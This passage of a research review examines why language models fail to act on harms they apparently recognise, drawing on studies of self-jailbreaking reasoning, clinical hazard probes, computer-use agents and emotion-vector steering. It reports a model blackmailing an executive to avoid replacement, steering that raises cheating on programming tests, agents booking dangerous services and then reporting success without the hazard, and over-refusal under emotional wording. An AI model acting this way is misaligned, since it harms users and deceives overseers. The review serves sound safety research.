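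This account fits the measurements, but Ifebi and colleagues didn't test it by changing the activations. When they classified the failures layer by layer, most were "mixed", with both signals weakened. They also counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so the figures for the bottom tier may include harmless or useless answers.

### Reasoning that argues for an answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so its text can show that it recognised a request as harmful and answered anyway. Yong and Bach (*Self-Jailbreaking*, 2025) studied chat models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%.

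In 20 to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, the reasoning contained a sentence that excused the request, usually with a harmless purpose that the user never mentioned. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful reasoning, uses the term "intent rationalization" for inventing a benign user. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal.

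When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95 to 99% of them unsafe. The test included no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The models' remarks in their reasoning are better evidence that they recognised the harm, because they made those remarks without being asked to judge the requests.

Yong and Bach then measured how these excuses changed the activations of one model, s1.1-7B. Whenever an excuse appeared, they had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone, then compared the two versions. The excuses lowered the projection onto a harmfulness direction by 2.9 on average and raised the projection onto a compliance direction by 3.1, while the rewritten sentences barely changed either projection. Steering the harm signal back up just after an excuse made refusals more common.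 The model therefore recognises the harm at first but fails to act on it, and as the reasoning goes on, the recognition itself partly fades. A probe that reads only the end of the reasoning could miss a signal that was clear near the start.

Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%. About 37% of the safe replies still had an excuse in their reasoning. The training seems to have reduced how often the model acted on its excuses more than how often it made them.

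Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure at the end of the model's reasoning. They trained a probe to predict refusal and ran it throughout the reasoning text of several models. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close it. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, and ablating 3% of these heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. Fine-tuning two models on the 700 examples with the largest drops also cut harmful answers on one test from about 32% to between 3% and 5%.

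The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether the signal persists through the reasoning. The studies used different models, and their probes may also measure different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful topic, which remains in the text even if the model reasons that the request is acceptable.

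There is good evidence that the reasoning text influences whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that holding this text constant made it much easier to predict whether four open models would refuse. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. Cutting the reasoning short can also make answers safer, according to work reviewed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

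Safety training may teach a model to produce better excuses for harmful answers. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests presented in one particular style. Halfway through this second round of training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a version that had never learned the rules. By the end, the two rates were about equal. Of the rule-trained model's harmful answers, 92% followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the other version. Reminding the model of its rules did not restore its refusals.

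The other version often treated a harmful request as a routine optimisation problem. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a request framed as game content led to fairly harmless-looking reasoning and then to a dangerous answer. Someone reading such reasoning would find no warning sign in it, and would need the model's activations to tell whether the model had missed the harm or had recognised it and answered anyway.

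## Hazards missed in medicine, retrieved documents and computer tasks

A request can be harmless even though the situation it involves is dangerous. A care coordinator might forward a message from a patient with dangerous symptoms, or a user might ask an agent to book a spa session where the water temperature is unsafe. The right response is to warn somebody or stop and check, whereas the harmful requests in the last section called for a refusal. It is harder to tell in these cases than with refusals whether a model missed the danger or detected it and carried on, partly because researchers have to decide which of many possible replies count as a warning.

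### Clinical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short patient cases. A panel of physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as anaphylaxis, a drug interaction, suicide risk or a privacy problem. The researchers prompted the models to indicate whether each case needed action and, if not, to offer reassurance.

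Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, warned about 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Basu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the physicians' labels from Qwen's activations, averaged over all the input tokens. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982 in cross-validation. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what it knows and what it does.

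The 53-point gap comes from subtracting 45.1 from 98.2, but the two numbers are on different scales. An AUROC of 0.982 doesn't mean that the probe catches 98.2% of hazards, and Qwen's 45.1% depends on its threshold for warning. Qwen's hits and false alarms give a d′ of 0.89, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.73, and a criterion of 0.57, which indicates a bias against warning. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct in 70%. The gap is smaller than 53 points in both AUROC and accuracy, but it is still large.

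Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. Basu and colleagues counted a reply as a warning if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". The prompt described the user to Qwen as a care coordinator, so a natural warning would be to contact the patient's healthcare provider, which isn't on the list. A refined list raised the share of hazards detected from 45.1% to 72.9%, so about half of the 79 apparent misses may have been warnings in other words.

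### What the clinical probe detects

The probe's score is also hard to interpret, because the hazardous and benign cases mostly came from different sources. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from an American public health programme. A classifier that used only the source, calling every physician-written case hazardous, would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of about 0.83, which is better than Qwen's answers.

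But the source can't explain the probe's whole score. This simple classifier would get 80 cases wrong, while the probe got only 15 wrong, so the probe must have been right about at least 65 of those 80.

Vocabulary may account for much of the rest. At layer 0, the earliest layer tested, a probe already had an AUROC of 0.964. The model has barely combined words at that depth, so an average over all the tokens mostly reflects which words the case contains. Later layers raised it by only 0.018. The probe had also learned from several hundred labelled cases what these physicians count as a hazard, while Qwen had only the prompt.

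The result therefore shows that the hazard labels can be decoded from Qwen's activations. It is much weaker evidence that Qwen had inferred, for example, that two medicines are dangerous together. To test that, researchers would need pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that creates the hazard.

### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of changing the models' internals so that the models would report hazards they had missed. A useful intervention should correct many misses without disrupting correct detections.

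| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted | Random control (corrected, disrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
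| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

The first row comes from a different model, Steerling-8B, and only from the physician-written cases. Steerling is a concept bottleneck model, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. The researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard and set them to various levels. Zero worked best, which is odd because these concepts should help the model notice a hazard. Turning off random concepts corrected even more misses than this did.

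These changes may be mostly chance. The researchers sampled the original replies at random, so the same model can warn about a case on one run and not on the next. If Steerling sampled a new reply to every case, with the same 36% chance of a warning each time, it would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. The random control came close to that, correcting 26 misses and losing 29 detections.

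For the second intervention, Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on Qwen's layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They raised the top 20 to their average level in cases that Qwen had detected, and then to twice that level, but neither increase had any effect. They suggest that later layers compensated.

A problem with the intervention seems at least as likely. The intervention replaces the model's activation with the SAE's approximate reconstruction, and the reconstruction error alone should change some borderline replies. In another part of the study, a random direction at strength 1 changed 14 classifications. The SAE also had about 1,455 features active on each token, far more than a sparse decomposition should need, so raising 20 of them may have had very little effect.

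The last two interventions, activation patching at layer 22 and the "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, are nearly the same. Both subtract the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones, scale the result to length 1 and add a multiple of it at the last token. Despite its name, the separator vector has no particular connection with truthfulness.

At strength 1, neither vector had a net benefit, and a random direction did about the same. At strength 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10 cases while a random direction had a net loss of 6, which suggests a real effect. The best result, at strength 10, still left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected, and it has no random control because the researchers ran out of their allotted computing time.

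Even this partial success may only reflect a change in wording. The researchers computed the vector from cases that their phrase list had marked as detected or missed, so it could capture the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's doctor". Adding the vector would then "correct" a miss by changing the phrasing. Basu and colleagues argue that the phrase list doesn't bias the comparison because they apply it to steered and unsteered replies alike, but that doesn't address this possibility. They also tested the vector on the hazards they had used to compute it.

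The steering results cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether Qwen became better at spotting hazards or just more likely to warn about any case. At strength 10, it detected 80 of the 144 hazardous cases. If steering had only lowered its threshold for warning and left its sensitivity (d′) at 0.89, false alarms would have risen from 40 to about 58 of the 256 benign cases. The same question arises when researchers inject a fear signal into a model that inspects damaged buildings.

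None of the four interventions moved Qwen along the direction the probe uses to separate hazardous from benign cases. The separator vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with that direction. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the signal behind the probe's 98.2% controls whether Qwen gives warnings, only that a good probe score didn't lead to a reliable way of correcting the model.

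Frontier models also sometimes fail to act on medical knowledge they have written down. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested them on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, apparently because it committed to some action more readily, and that action was often wrong. A low rate is therefore not enough to make a model safe.

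### Contradictory documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. The documents may conflict about whether something is safe. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested what models do when this happens. They wrote six conversations of four turns each and added false reassurances to 30% of the documents. In one conversation, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D and whether high doses are safe, then points out that the sources conflict, and finally asks what dose to take.

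The researchers checked whether the model acknowledged the conflict in the third turn, and used a smaller model to judge whether its advice in the fourth was dangerous. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged the conflict most often, in 51% of conversations, but the judge rated 67% of its final answers dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in only 12%, and the judge rated 18% of its final answers dangerous. Within each of the four main models, acknowledging the conflict made little difference to the chance of a dangerous answer.

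These percentages are unreliable. The judge barely agreed with human raters (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), mainly because it marked answers as dangerous for discussing a risk. Humans rated 15% of a sample of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as dangerous. The measure of acknowledgement is also crude. It looks for keywords, and "however" accounts for 41% to 68% of the matches.

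Yu and colleagues admit these problems and base their main claim on human ratings, which also showed almost no link between acknowledgement and danger. But the human-rated samples are small. For Mistral, the raters found an acknowledgement in four of 50 conversations (8%), which is too few to estimate a danger rate.

The figures given for the claim that the gap widens in larger models are also inconsistent. Human raters reportedly judged 10 of the 11 Qwen2.5-32B answers that acknowledged the conflict to be dangerous, but the same table gives an overall danger rate of 24% for 25 answers, which is only six dangerous answers.

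The more useful evidence, from changing the prompt, suggests that getting a model to mention a conflict doesn't guarantee a safer recommendation. When told to state any uncertainty, Llama-3-8B acknowledged the conflict in 92% of conversations instead of 24%, but its danger rate rose from 39% to 47%. The same instruction cut Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate from 67% to 35%. Human ratings moved in the same directions, though the samples were again small.

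Yu and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's activations from the third turn to predict whether the judge would rate the fourth-turn answer as dangerous. The most accurate probe, at the first layer, was right 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell in deeper layers. The researchers call this "representation without utilization", meaning that the model represents the danger but doesn't use that information.

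The probe doesn't support that description. Its labels record what the model later did, and every conversation contained a conflict, so the probe wasn't trained to detect danger in the documents. Finding a signal that predicts the model's later behaviour is no reason to think the model ignores that signal. A drop in accuracy at deeper layers doesn't show that the information went unused either, because those layers may have converted it into another form.

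The probe could also have scored 64.5% by recognising the topic. Suppose the judge rated 65% of answers dangerous in three of the six conversations and 35% in the other three. A probe that detected only which conversation an answer came from would be right 65% of the time. The researchers used 200 examples from all six conversations and don't describe testing the probe on a conversation left out of its training.

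Yu and colleagues also found that relative attention to words such as "conflicting" in the previous turn was two to four times as high in dangerous answers. This makes it less likely that the model had simply lost track of the conflict. But the model would attend to those words anyway if its answer mentioned the conflict before giving bad advice. Yu and colleagues say their evidence about mechanism is only correlational and that interventions on the activations are still needed.

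### Harm spread across several screens

A computer-use agent is a model that receives screenshots and responds with clicks and typing. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 tasks in which no single screen shows a danger. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The session page describes a hot tub at 40 °C. The agent has to combine the two facts before it confirms the booking.

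Each task has a harmless version that differs in one fact, such as a tub at 32 °C. The two versions share a source and nearly all their wording, which avoids the main weakness of the clinical cases. Other versions state the hazard in a single sentence and change only where that sentence appears. The researchers scored each run from the booking site's records, so the results don't depend on keywords or a judge.

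The general-purpose models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, excluding two agents specially trained for computer use, confirmed the harmful booking in 71% to 92% of runs without written reasoning and in 17.5% to 52% with it. They completed 92% to nearly 100% of the matching harmless tasks. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but they also completed less of the harmless work.

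In the table, a hit is any run that didn't confirm the harmful booking, and a false alarm is any harmless task left unfinished. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published rates.

| Agent | Harmful bookings confirmed | Harmless tasks not completed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 78.0% | 0.9% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
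| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high effort | 17.5% | 7.0% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 16.4% | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | 0.7% | 34.5% | 2.9 | −1.0 |

Claude Opus 5 separates harmful from harmless bookings somewhat better than the later DeepSeek version, but much of the difference in harm between them comes from Claude Opus 5's lower criterion. GPT-6.1-sol's figures are less certain because 26% of its runs on harmful tasks never finished. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed no harmful bookings and completed 78% of the harmless tasks, so it probably discriminates better than any model in the table.

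### What agents say when asked

To find out whether the agents had recognised the danger, Zhou and colleagues showed the same models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models they tested answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. As agents, the same models carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful bookings, and they had answered "stop" to more than 80% of the ones they carried out. Without reasoning, their judgments were much worse. They answered "stop" for 62% to 73% of harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of harmless ones.

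The midpoints of the ranges with reasoning give a d′ of about 2.7 and a criterion of about −0.2. The two DeepSeek versions that reasoned while acting had d′ values of 2.0 and 2.4, with criteria of 1.1 and 0.3. So the models seem to discriminate somewhat less well when they act, and to need considerably more evidence before they stop. Asking a model directly about stopping may itself make it more cautious.

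The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence, since nobody had asked them about safety. The later DeepSeek version stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of the runs in which it then confirmed a harmful booking. In one task it wrote that an MRI scan would be dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this "a potential safety issue" and booked the scan. It then usually reported success without mentioning the danger. Without reasoning, the earlier version mentioned the relevant fact about the person in only about 1% of its harmful runs.

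These agents may no longer have had the information about the danger when they confirmed the booking. At each step, an agent's input contained only the current screenshot, the two before it, and its own earlier replies and actions, without its earlier reasoning. A typical task takes 10 to 12 steps, so an agent could state the conflict in its reasoning and, a few steps later, have neither the fact nor that reasoning in its input. The researchers classified all of a run's text up to the confirmation, so their figures don't separate runs where the agent had lost this information from runs where it still had it and went ahead.

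Another experiment suggests that forgetting contributes to missed hazards. Zhou and colleagues paused the earlier DeepSeek version on the final review page and asked whether to carry out the action. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on screen in the site's record, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. Across all the tasks, asking the question first lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it.

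### Where the warning appears

An explicit warning also had very different effects depending on where the agent read it. These are the shares of harmful bookings that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash confirmed:

| Where the hazard appeared | No reasoning | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Only in separate facts on different pages | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In one sentence of the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, as a quotation from the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
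| In the user's instruction, in the user's own words | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The second and third rows use the same sentence from the same person, so most of the difference comes from moving it from the screen to the instruction. Zhou and colleagues call this a channel effect. Agents may give more weight to instructions than to text in a screenshot, and a user who passes on a warning may seem to care about it. The instruction also stays in the agent's input throughout the task, whereas the email drops out after a few screens.

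The agent also violated limits unrelated to danger. The researchers replaced some of the safety limits with budgets and similar limits, such as a rule against booking tours above £250. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek violated it in 100% of runs without reasoning and 93% with it, compared with 82% and 53% for the matching safety limits. Danger therefore had some influence on the agent's actions, though the agent often failed to act on it. Telling the agent to check for anything unsafe before each action cut harmful bookings by about 22 percentage points in both settings.

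All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers measured no activations, so SEAM can't show whether a danger representation was present when the agent clicked to confirm.

Another behavioural test suggests that many unsafe actions happen because the model doesn't recognise the risk. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped 20 models partway through tool-use tasks and had other models grade their next thought and action. In the most common unsafe pattern, the model showed no recognition of the risk and carried out the request. Models generally acted more safely when their reasoning identified a risk, but about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even when it had spelled out the consequences.

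### From judging an action to choosing it

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined activations in a simulated workplace where models choose between software tools. In the main scenarios, a tool call would work but break a stated policy, such as a rule about consent or access. "Unsafe" here means forbidden by the policy, so the danger is less direct than in a medical case. The researchers asked each model either to judge the action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose what to do next.

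In 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16. Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35 and Gemma-3-27B in all 60. These counts reflect preferences computed from the probabilities each model gave to the options, not actions the models carried out.

The researchers trained a probe on activations from the judgment question and applied it unchanged to activations from the action question. On kinds of scenario not seen in training, the probe's AUROC at its best layer was between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the model. A probe could therefore still decode whether the action was allowed when the model chose. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) similarly finds that linear probes on agents' activations can detect risk more reliably than the outputs of guard models do.

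Chen and colleagues then steered the models. In each model, they found one direction that pushed the judgment toward BLOCK and another that pushed the choice away from the forbidden action. The first direction strongly changed the judgment, but its effect on the choice was only 1% to 4% as large as the second direction's. This suggests that the signal controlling the stated judgment has little effect on the action. The clinical and document studies lack this kind of causal evidence.

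However, the direction may control the word BLOCK more than the judgment behind it. The researchers derived it from whatever most changed the relative probability of the two answers, and a direction that changes which word the model writes needn't change which tool it chooses. They partly addressed this with a second test. They replaced the activation at the judgment position with one from a matching scenario with a different policy, while keeping the written verdict fixed. This had almost no effect on the later choice.

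That result shows the choice doesn't depend much on the activation at that one position. The model could still read the policy from the rest of the prompt, so a danger representation elsewhere might have influenced the action.

The written verdict did affect the models' choices, as an explicit BLOCK cue in the prompt strongly shifted all three away from the forbidden action. In Mistral, swapping the activation changed the later choice only when it also changed the written verdict. An agent may therefore act on a warning in its context even when the internal state that would produce the same warning has little effect. This fits the large difference in SEAM between a hazard that the user states and one that the agent must work out.

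## Fear and threat representations and their effect on caution

Models often miss hazards because they need a lot of evidence before they give a warning, as Qwen did with the clinical cases. Frightened people tend to need less evidence. Language models have internal signals for fear and threat, presumably because they learned to predict text about frightened people. If those signals affect how a model handles real hazards, strengthening them might make it more careful. But the signals could have no effect outside emotional writing, or could push the model toward a different response to threat, such as aggression.

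### Fear vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for fear is

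v(afraid) = mean activation on "afraid" stories − mean activation across all the emotions

The vectors also picked up some variation unrelated to emotion. To reduce it, the researchers found the main directions along which neutral texts differ and removed them from every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A vector made from stories about frightened characters might respond only to frightened language. To test this, the researchers wrote a message in which a user has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, varying only the dose. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that activation of the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous, while activation of the "calm" vector fell.

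The researchers took this reading just before the reply. In eight other conversations, emotion readings at this position predicted the emotion in the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59). A high "afraid" reading could therefore reflect the worried tone of the upcoming reply rather than a judgment about the dose.

In a version of the test that gives better evidence, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" signal was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, even on the tokens of the user's cheerful message. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference, but the gap grew in later layers, where the model can combine the dose with the drug's name and the rest of the message. The signal seems to track what the dose means, since neither the digit nor the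 user's mood is frightening.

These two fear signals are danger representations in the broad sense, because they carry information about a hazard that the user never mentions. But the Tylenol result is only a measurement, and it doesn't show whether the "afraid" signal controls caution. To test that, researchers would have to add the signal while the model processes the 1,000 mg message and see whether the model starts to warn the user, or remove it during the 8,000 mg message and see whether the warning disappears.

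### Steering emotions

The strongest causal results in the study concern emotions other than fear. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity by how often the model chose it. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Adding the model's internal representation of "blissful" while it read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the representation of "hostile" lowered it by 303.

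They also steered an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test. The model plays an email assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report a rate of 72% when the researchers steered toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and 0% when they did the opposite.

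*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" also increased reward hacking, with the rate of cheating on impossible programming tests rising from 5% to 70%. Some of the reasoning behind the cheating was calm and methodical, so a person monitoring that text would have seen no sign of desperation.

These experiments show that the "desperate" and "calm" vectors influence misaligned behaviour, but not that fear makes a model careful. "Desperate" had nearly the opposite effect. The closest result for fear is Anthropic's finding that reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. This is a causal effect on restraint, but "nervous" isn't the signal that rose with the Tylenol dose, and refraining from blackmail is a different behaviour from warning somebody about an overdose.

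Other experiments suggest that unpleasant emotions don't all have the same effect. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg on models that normally chose to harm the user in at most 4% of trials. Steering along a pain direction raised this rate to between 25% and 75%, while steering with a fear vector of the same size did not. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that steering Gemma 3 12B, an open model, along a desperate-versus-calm direction could increase or decrease blackmail. The direction that distinguished runs with blackmail from runs without it could be decoded but was hard to steer with.

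Emotional wording can also make a model more cautious when a request is no more dangerous. *EmoRSS* (2026) added such wording to harmless requests while keeping their content the same, and models became more likely to offer reassurance without answering. The researchers linked this over-refusal to a shift along a refusal direction.

### Fear or the concept of fear

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on people influenced by an emotion. They say the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

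The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object even to the limited term. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and its neural pattern varies between people and occasions. They argue that a consistent fear vector looks more like a learned representation of the concept of fear than fear itself. They also argue that a language model can't narrow its attention in response to an emotion, because the structure of its computation is fixed.

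The last argument is weak because what a model's attention heads attend to depends on its activations, even though its weights are fixed while it runs. Goel and colleagues found a refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that moved attention away from the correct answer, and a fear vector could in principle do something similar. The broader objection is reasonable, but a vector that represents only the concept of fear could still control whether the model acts cautiously.

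Other models have similar emotion vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using nine stories per emotion. The main axis of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. This structure peaked at layer 16 of 42 in Gemma and then largely disappeared, while in Apertus it emerged only in the second half of the network. A layer that works for reading fear in one model may therefore not work in another.

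This is limited support for a fear signal that tracks danger. Sofroniew and colleagues expected to find the pleasantness axis, since even a simple numerical summary of the emotion words might produce it. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer the open models, so their results don't show whether those models use these vectors.

### Injecting fear into a building inspector

Zhou's FearCaut-Qwen experiment directly tests whether a fear signal changes how a model judges a physical hazard. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads images and text, and it assesses photographs of buildings after earthquakes in two stages. First it writes a structured report of the damage. Then it reads the report along with three similar past cases and the relevant inspection rules, and rates the building Green (safe to occupy), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). The rating is the label to which the model gives the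 highest probability.

The test set has 65 buildings, of which 37 are truly Red (unsafe), 11 Yellow and 17 Green. Without steering, the model rated only ten buildings Red. All ten were truly Red, but it missed the other 27.

Zhou took the fear direction from photographs unrelated to earthquakes, drawn from FindingEmo, a collection of scenes that people had labelled with emotions. Some frightening scenes show rubble or disasters, and a direction made from them might detect damaged buildings instead of fear. Zhou therefore removed any image that resembled a subject on a forbidden list, along with near-duplicates, which excluded 45% of the fear images. The direction is the difference in mean activations between 211 of the remaining fear images and 211 neutral ones, at layers 22 to 24 of 28.

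Zhou used the emotion photographs to choose the steering strength and fixed it before testing any buildings. It was half the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes. At twice that strength, the model's accuracy at naming emotions fell from 61% to 34%.

Adding the fear direction during both stages raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model rated Red from 27.0% to 75.7%. Subtracting it eliminated Red ratings. A random direction of the same size raised the share by only 5.4 percentage points, and a happiness direction raised it by 2.7 points (one building). Neither of these two increases was statistically significant.

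### More warnings, but no better discrimination

The extra detections could mean that fear helped the model detect damage, or only that it made the model more likely to rate any building Red. To distinguish these, we need to know the number of false alarms, meaning Red ratings for buildings that should be Green or Yellow.

Without steering, the model had 10 hits among 37 unsafe buildings and no false alarms among the other 28. Because one of the rates is zero, Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

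H = 10.5 / 38 = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.59

F = 0.5 / 29 = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.11

d′ = −0.59 + 2.11 = 1.52

c = −½(−0.59 − 2.11) = 1.35

With fear added, the model rated 38 buildings Red. A detection rate of 75.7% is 28 hits out of 37, so the other ten were false alarms:

H = 28.5 / 38 = 0.750, so z(H) = 0.67

F = 10.5 / 29 = 0.362, so z(F) = −0.35

d′ = 0.67 + 0.35 = 1.03 (rounded from the unrounded values)

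c = −½(0.67 − 0.35) = −0.16

These values match the reported changes of −0.49 in d′ and −1.52 in c. The table includes two other conditions, whose counts follow from the published rates.

| Direction | Unsafe buildings rated Red | Other buildings rated Red | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 37 | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 of 37 | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 of 37 | 0 of 28 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
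| Random direction added | 12 of 37 | 2 of 28 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The fear direction therefore made the model much more likely to report danger, but no better at distinguishing unsafe buildings from the rest. Its criterion for reporting danger moved from far above the midpoint to slightly below it.

The apparent loss of discrimination is much less certain. The original d′ of 1.52 depends heavily on the unsteered model having made no false alarms. If it had wrongly rated one building Red, its d′ would be 1.03 by the same formulas, equal to the steered value.

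Zhou also tried a simpler method, leaving the model unchanged and lowering the probability required for a Red rating. Lowering it until 38 buildings were rated Red gave a d′ of 0.53, which corresponds to 25 hits and 13 false alarms. The two methods differ by only three unsafe buildings and three others, too few to establish Zhou's conclusion that steering preserves discrimination better than changing the threshold from outside. If the evidence followed the two equal bell curves that the formulas assume, moving the threshold wouldn't have changed d′. It fell from 1.52 to 0.53, which is another reason not to rely on the 1.52.

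Whether the new criterion is an improvement depends on where the model is used. In this test, where more than half the buildings were unsafe, steering found 18 more unsafe buildings and added ten false alarms, which seems a good trade-off. If the same rates held in a town where 100 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, steering would find about 49 more of them and wrongly rate about 321 others Red.

The mix of buildings also helped raise ordinary accuracy scores, because Red was so often the right answer and the unsteered model seldom gave it. Macro-F1, which gives the three ratings equal weight, rose from 0.38 to 0.56. That increase does not by itself show that fear helped the model understand damage. Replacing the model's own damage reports with correct ones did improve discrimination, raising d′ to 2.42, but c stayed high at 0.91.

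### Where the fear direction acts

Zhou repeated the experiment with the fear direction active in only one stage. Steering the model only while it wrote the damage report increased the number of unsafe buildings detected by 17, which was 94% of the full effect. Steering only the later decision, with every report and retrieved document held fixed, increased it by one. So the direction works mainly by changing what the model writes about the photographs, which then affects the decision.

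The steered reports described worse damage on average. But the reports also described worse damage when Zhou subtracted the fear direction, even though the model then gave no Red ratings. Changes in reported severity correlated only weakly (0.31) with changes in the final rating. Something else in the reports must have affected the ratings, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

The parts of the model that recognise fear in photographs did not cause the change in ratings either. Zhou found 256 neurons, single coordinates inside the MLPs, that helped the model name fear. Silencing them lowered its detection of frightening scenes by 12.9 percentage points and barely affected its detection of other emotions. But silencing or amplifying them changed the number of unsafe buildings it detected by only one. Their overlap with the neurons most associated with Red buildings was also no greater than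 expected by chance.

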